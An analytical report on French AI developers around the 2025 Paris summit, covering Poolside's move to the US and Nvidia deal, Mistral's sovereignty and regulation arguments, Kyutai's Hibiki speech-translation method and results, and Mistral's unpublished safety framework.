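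Poolside has moved much further from France. In September 2024, *AI startup Poolside nears $3 billion valuation before ever releasing product* (Berthelot and Ghosh, 2024) still described it as based in Paris. By December 2025, its headquarters were in San Francisco and it invited its 150 employees to a monthly work week at its Paris branch, according to Wikipedia's *Poolside AI*.

Poolside's plans for compute also depended on American companies. Late in 2025 it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, but it missed the deadline and lost the cluster. A deal with the American cloud company CoreWeave also fell through, and Poolside split itself into an infrastructure company and a model company to suit different investors, according to the Financial Times' *Poolside hunts data centre partners after CoreWeave deal falls through*.

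In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a licence to Poolside's model-building software and to offer jobs to 109 of its staff. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*, reported that Nvidia was also investing $1 billion in the remaining company, valuing it at $12 billion before the investment. The founders told investors that the deal was "not an acquisition", which is legally correct. They are staying, and the licence is not exclusive. But Kant had recently said that fewer than 115 engineers and researchers, including himself, had built Poolside's latest model. The AI newsletter Latent Space concluded that Nvidia's offers covered the overwhelming majority of Poolside's technical staff.

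The founders' explanation supports Mensch's view that a developer without its own compute cannot keep up. It is also discouraging for Mistral, which bought 13,800 chips for Bruyères-le-Châtel. The founders told investors that 10,000 to 20,000 GB300 chips would be enough for a model to rival the current frontier, but that next year's models would need a cluster far more than ten times larger.

### From revenue to permission

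By the May 2026 hearing, Mensch was arguing not only about money but also that a foreign supplier could refuse access. He told the hearing, which only five deputies attended, that AI was now at the heart of military command centres and that France could not let Mythos scan its army's code. He said Europe had about two years to build its own infrastructure before it became a "vassal state".

His estimates of European spending on AI were inconsistent. He expected European employers to spend 10% of their payroll on AI within three or four years, as Mistral already did, and put this at about 1 trillion a year. Later he said 8 trillion, based on €10,000 for each of 400 million people, which is actually 4 trillion. And 400 million is closer to Europe's whole population than to its workforce. The lowest figure is the most believable, but even that would be an enormous import bill.

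The warning about access came true within weeks. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to its most powerful models, and in response the company withdrew Mythos and another model, Fable, entirely, according to AFP's *Europe risks ‘total irrelevance’ without sovereign tech*. The cut-off was temporary, but European companies and governments had been seeking access to Mythos to find flaws in their software. Mensch called the episode "a validation of what we've been warning our customers about".

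He had a right to say so, but the episode is also a warning about Mistral. The US Commerce Department, which Nolan says imposed the cut-off, also controls exports of advanced chips. An export ban would stop Mistral's expansion plans, but the chips already installed in Essonne would keep running, so its customers would not lose service overnight the way Mythos users did.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, complained that month of "sovereignty washing", in which companies market products as sovereign even though they do nothing for a country's resilience. He wanted a national company to control the infrastructure. This definition suits his business, because Cohere has no data centres and plans to run its models in local firms' data centres, such as Mistral's. Mistral also uses the word flexibly. In August it announced a collaboration with HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, on what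 Mistral (2026) called "sovereign AI" for Saudi Arabia, although Mistral is a foreign supplier there.

### Should Europe still build frontier models?

Even after the access cut-off, some European leaders were saying by October 2026 that the continent should leave the most advanced models to others. Mensch called this "a fundamental mistake" in his 15 October essay "Build or surrender". Europe had done the same with the internet, he wrote, and now paid American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. The owner of a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. On 20 October Mensch said that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*).

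Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, agreed with him. He said software companies were already moving money from engineers' salaries to AI models, and without European models that money would go to the United States. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and the head of Legora, a Swedish company that makes AI tools for lawyers, disagreed. They argued that Europe had more to gain from using frontier AI than from building it. At the Paris summit, von der Leyen had told world leaders that the AI race was "far from over" and global leadership was "still up for grabs".

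Executives on both sides were defending their own businesses, since Mistral and DeepL sell models and Legora builds on them. The June cut-off is the best evidence for Mensch's position, because any product built only on Mythos would have stopped working. But a company worried about another cut-off can protect itself without a European model by downloading a Chinese one and running it on European servers, as long as Chinese developers keep publishing good ones. Mistral itself now sells that option.

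Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold over the next year. If Poolside's founders are right about how fast computing requirements are growing, that won't be enough to catch up with the leading American AI companies.

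## What did they say about regulation, open weights and safety?

Mensch also said the most about these subjects, nearly always outside the summit. Kyutai's position is visible mainly in its releases, and H Company's in an interview four months after the summit.

### What did the AI Act require in February 2025?

At the time of the summit, the EU AI Act required almost nothing of these companies' models. It had been in force since August 2024, but its rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, applied only from 2 August 2025. Regulators could enforce those rules one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

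The duties depend partly on how much computing goes into training. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, puts the lower threshold at 10^23 calculations, above which a developer must meet transparency requirements and respect European copyright law. Above 10^25, a model is legally presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must also assess and reduce that risk and keep the model secure. CSET lists GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this group.

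Because the Act is vague about how to do this, independent experts were drafting a Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with it. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), issued a month after the summit, confirmed an advantage for open developers by exempting models under a free and open-source licence from its transparency chapter, unless they posed systemic risk. Its copyright chapter still applied to all developers.

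### Did Mensch change his mind about regulation?

His view stayed much the same from 2024 to 2026, but his emphasis changed. While the EU was negotiating the Act, he argued that it should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying models. The French government supported him. In Coffey's *AI showcase pays off for France, but US tech scepticism endures*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French think tank Ifri says that France had wanted to protect "this French nugget". Cédric O, a former digital minister and co-founder of Mistral, had warned that the law could "kill" the company.

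By May 2024, Mensch had told TIME that the Act was "very workable" because Mistral already documented and evaluated its models. His remaining worry was disclosing training data, since how Mistral selected and processed it was one of the company's main trade secrets. On 4 March 2025, three weeks after the summit, he said the law had been premature and too focused on technology but was "in a workable state" (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*). He thought Europe had bigger problems, including its fragmented market.

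In July 2025, about fifty European companies sent a letter asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years, and the Commission refused. ActuIA's profile *Arthur Mensch* links him to the letter but doesn't say whether he signed it. The same month, Mistral became the first leading developer to agree to sign the finished Code of Practice. MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reported that OpenAI followed on 11 July. Meta declined to sign.

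Mistral could sign the Code and still have doubts about regulating models or want a delay. Regulators assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, so signing is the simplest way to comply with a law that applies anyway. In a later policy playbook, Mistral asked for something close to a delay, proposing that new rules apply only once the standards and guidelines for them exist. It also called for merging overlapping requirements "without sacrificing underlying regulatory goals".

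Mensch was harsher in his May 2026 testimony to the National Assembly. He said regulation favours large companies because only they can absorb the cost, and because American companies have far more lobbyists in Brussels to shape the rules. But by his own figures, five of Mistral's 1,000 employees worked on compliance. He admitted that Mistral could afford them, and said he was worried about new founders, who might be scared into leaving for the United States.

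He still considered the lack of a single market the main burden. To set up in about ten European countries, he had signed hundreds of documents and opened dozens of bank accounts. This is consistent with what he said in 2025, and he did not ask for the Act to be repealed in any of these statements. But he now described companies smaller than Mistral as the victims, whereas in 2024 the victim had been a small Mistral defending its trade secrets. If he is right that rules favour big companies, Mistral is now large enough for them to give it an advantage over new European rivals.

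### How did this compare with Vance and von der Leyen?

The US vice-president, JD Vance, attacked "excessive regulation" in his speech at the Grand Palais on 11 February. He said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies (De Ruiter, 2025, *US Vice President JD Vance challenges Europe's 'excessive regulation' of AI*). Von der Leyen replied that AI had to be safe and needed public confidence, but also promised to cut red tape.

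Mensch is closer to von der Leyen. He agrees with Vance that heavy rules put off entrepreneurs, but he objects that European rules help American companies, while Vance objected that they hurt them. He also told the deputies that Americans exploit the idea that Europe is too bureaucratic to innovate, and that Europeans believe it themselves. He called this a form of colonialism. The complaint was odd because he had said in the same answer that regulation was driving founders to America.

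### Why publish a model's weights?

Mensch's main argument for open weights is that they give customers control, because Mistral can hand over the software and then, as he told TIME, "disappear from the loop". Developers can also start building for free and pay Mistral later for faster or better-managed versions. He thinks openness makes software safer as well, because many people can inspect it.

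Openness was also a way for a small company to compete. Mensch told the deputies that he and his co-founders had seen an oligopoly forming in the United States, and that giving models away was a technique for displacing established companies. Openness also helped with hiring. He told Goldman (2025), in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*, that scientists want to contribute to their field and usually care less about a company's business success.

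At the time of the summit, Mistral published many models under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, even commercially. It sold its premium models only as a paid service and kept its training data secret. In March 2025 Mensch called this "as open as you can be", which was an exaggeration, since Mistral could have published the premium models and the data too. He had been more candid with TIME, saying that Mistral had always meant to charge for some of its best work.

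There is less evidence of where H Company and Poolside stood on open weights. H launched three agents in June 2025. *France's H Company releases 3 new agentic models* (Davies) covered their prices and performance but not whether the weights could be downloaded. Poolside's founders made no known statement on open weights around the time of the summit.

### Kyutai's Hibiki

Kyutai's Hibiki, which Pérez presented four days before the summit, is a good example of an open release. It translates speech simultaneously, speaking English while the French speaker is still talking. Like human interpreters, it has to learn how long to wait before speaking. If it starts too early, it has to guess the rest of the sentence, and if it waits too long, the listener falls behind.

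*High-Fidelity Simultaneous Speech-To-Speech Translation* (Labiausse, Mazaré and colleagues, 2025) explains how the model translates spoken French into spoken English. A program converts the incoming sound into numerical codes 12.5 times a second. At each step, the model takes in the latest French codes and predicts a piece of English text, which guides how it generates the codes for the English speech. A second program turns those codes into sound.

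The researchers had too few recordings of well-timed interpretation to train on, so they made their own. They transcribed about 40,000 hours of French speech, translated it by machine and generated English audio in the original speakers' voices. To work out how long to delay each English word, they gave an ordinary text-translation system the French sentence one word at a time and watched how its predictions changed.

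Let p(j, i) be the probability that this system gives to English word j after reading the first i French words. The method matches word j to the French word i for which log p(j, i) − log p(j, i − 1) is largest, meaning the French word that most improves the prediction of j. In the paper's example, "into" becomes likely once the French "en" appears. The researchers added silences to the English audio so that no word came before the French word it depended on. Hibiki learned when to wait by training on these recordings.

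They tested this against simpler timing rules, using BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference.

| Timing of the English in training | BLEU | Average lag in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Fixed delay of 10 seconds | 22.5 | 9.0 |
| Wait for the end of each sentence | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| Kyutai's word-by-word method | 25.9 | 5.6 |

The method matched the quality of waiting for whole sentences, with about a quarter of the lag. Hibiki also did better than Seamless, an earlier Meta system, which scored 23.9 on the same long recordings but was 1.4 seconds faster.

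Labiausse and colleagues call Hibiki the first model to offer an experience close to that of professional interpreters. Listener ratings support this for audio quality, which scored 3.78 out of 5, against 4.18 for real interpreters and 2.22 for Seamless, but nobody asked the listeners whether the translations were correct. The smaller phone version was weaker. It did well on long recordings, but on short clips it scored 26.7 against 33.8 for Seamless, and it preserved the speaker's voice slightly less well.

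Kyutai released Hibiki's weights under CC-BY 4.0, which allows any use that credits the laboratory, and the code under the MIT and Apache licences. It also published 900 hours of its artificial training data, according to Slator's *Makers of Open Source Model Hibiki Promise 'High-Fidelity' Speech Translation*. But Kyutai's *Model Card for Hibiki* describes a first stage of training on 7 million hours of English audio and 450,000 hours of French, which the release did not include. Others can therefore run and adapt Hibiki but can't rebuild it from scratch. Its successor, which Kyutai released in February 2026, also translates from Spanish, Portuguese and German (Kyutai's *Hibiki-Zero*).

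### What if an open model turns out to be dangerous?

In Hibiki's model card, Kyutai prohibits using the model to impersonate people, an obvious concern because it copies voices. But the laboratory can't enforce that rule on people who have downloaded the model, or take their copies back. Hibiki only translates spoken French into English, so the possible harm is fairly small, but a more capable model could do much more damage.

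In 2024, Mensch told TIME, "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models," and said he could not foresee Mistral developing a model that it would have to withhold. He compared models to C, a programming language that nobody has banned even though people write malicious software with it.

The comparison with the C programming language is weak because a capable model can write malicious software itself. People can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't stop them or recall the model. Mensch himself says Mistral's models can match Anthropic's Mythos at finding known software flaws, which helps attackers as well as defenders.

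He has two better replies. The first is that customers want a model nobody can take away, and the American cut-off of Mythos in June 2026 showed why. The second is that hacking ability is rising at the same pace in several developers' models, including Chinese ones, so withholding one model would achieve little. This second argument is convincing for a model whose abilities are already widely available, but not for the first model to gain a dangerous new ability.

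Mistral's practice follows from his view that rules belong on applications. In 2026 it released the weights of Mistral Medium 3.5 and left most of the safety controls to the companies that deploy it, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card* (2026). Criminals who use the model won't add those controls, though a company such as a bank probably will.

### What did the founders say about safety?

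None of the four developers is on record discussing severe risks from AI during the summit week. Mensch's reported remarks were about data centres, customers and European independence.

A better-known comment of his, that the American fascination with AI outsmarting humans is "very religious", comes from a 2024 Fortune article. Fortune also carries it under the date 4 February 2025, so it is easy to mistake for a comment on the summit. He has since become more dismissive. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, he called warnings about extreme risks a diversion and said he was more worried about AI's influence on how people think and vote. In May he accused an American competitor of marketing through fear.

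He takes more ordinary risks seriously. He told the deputies that Mistral has a dedicated safety and security team, and that about ten designers work on keeping people alert when AI helps them make decisions, because people think less as the machine does more. He said Mistral tells the armed forces how reliable its tools are but claims no say over how the military uses them, because it lacks the democratic legitimacy to decide.

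Kantor made a similar promise about human control in June 2025, the month H replaced him. He told Davies that people would "always be at the centre" of H's systems, and gave the example of an agent that drafts an email but leaves a person to send it. That safeguard is sensible for email, but he also described an agent that clicks and scrolls through websites for the user, and did not say which of those actions would need a person's approval.

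### Did Mistral publish the safety framework it had promised?

In May 2024 Mistral was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework for handling severe risks. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company would define which risks were intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. It had to publish details of these thresholds before the summit in France. Mistral did not publish a framework before the summit, or for at least the rest of 2025.

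*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, still showed Mistral without a framework in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Of the 20 signatories by then, twelve had published a framework, IBM and Samsung had published something narrower, and six had published nothing: Mistral, 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. H, Kyutai and Poolside had never signed, so the deadline did not apply to them.

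The month Mistral signed, Mensch told TIME that it intended "to compete on the frontier", which would be hard to square with an argument that its models were not advanced enough to need a framework. It is unclear whether Mistral has published one in 2026, but the Code of Practice may force it to write one anyway. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, a speaker explained that the Code requires a safety and security framework for models with systemic risk, and that this is essentially the document promised in Seoul. The framework has to cover biological and other weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The AI Office can demand compliance with the Code, which nobody could do with the Seoul promise.

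### What did critics say about the summit?

Many people who work on AI safety thought the summit had sidelined safety. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasted Paris with the Bletchley and Seoul summits, which had focused tightly on safety. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*, attendees said the push towards deregulation could start a race to the bottom on safety and standards.

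Müller and Spielkamp, writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, objected to spending billions on ever larger models that use huge amounts of energy and enrich a few companies. A safety researcher might accept large models if their developers tested them properly, but Müller and Spielkamp wanted smaller, targeted systems instead. Their criticism applies directly to Mistral, which makes general-purpose models and was planning its own data centre.

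France had chosen this change of focus by July 2024, when Pouget (2024) wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that the organisers had given less priority to the risks from the most advanced models in order to promote openness and innovation. The organisers argued that AI raises many other questions, such as who has access to it and how it affects jobs and the environment. Even Müller and Spielkamp welcomed the attention to sustainability and the launch of Current AI, a public-interest AI initiative.

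In the summit's declaration, more than 60 countries, including China, promised to make AI "safe, secure, and trustworthy", alongside goals on access, human rights and the environment. The declaration was not binding, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it. De Roucy-Rochegonde called their absence "a slap in the face for French diplomacy". She had expected the American refusal but not the British one, since the Bletchley summit had produced a similar declaration.
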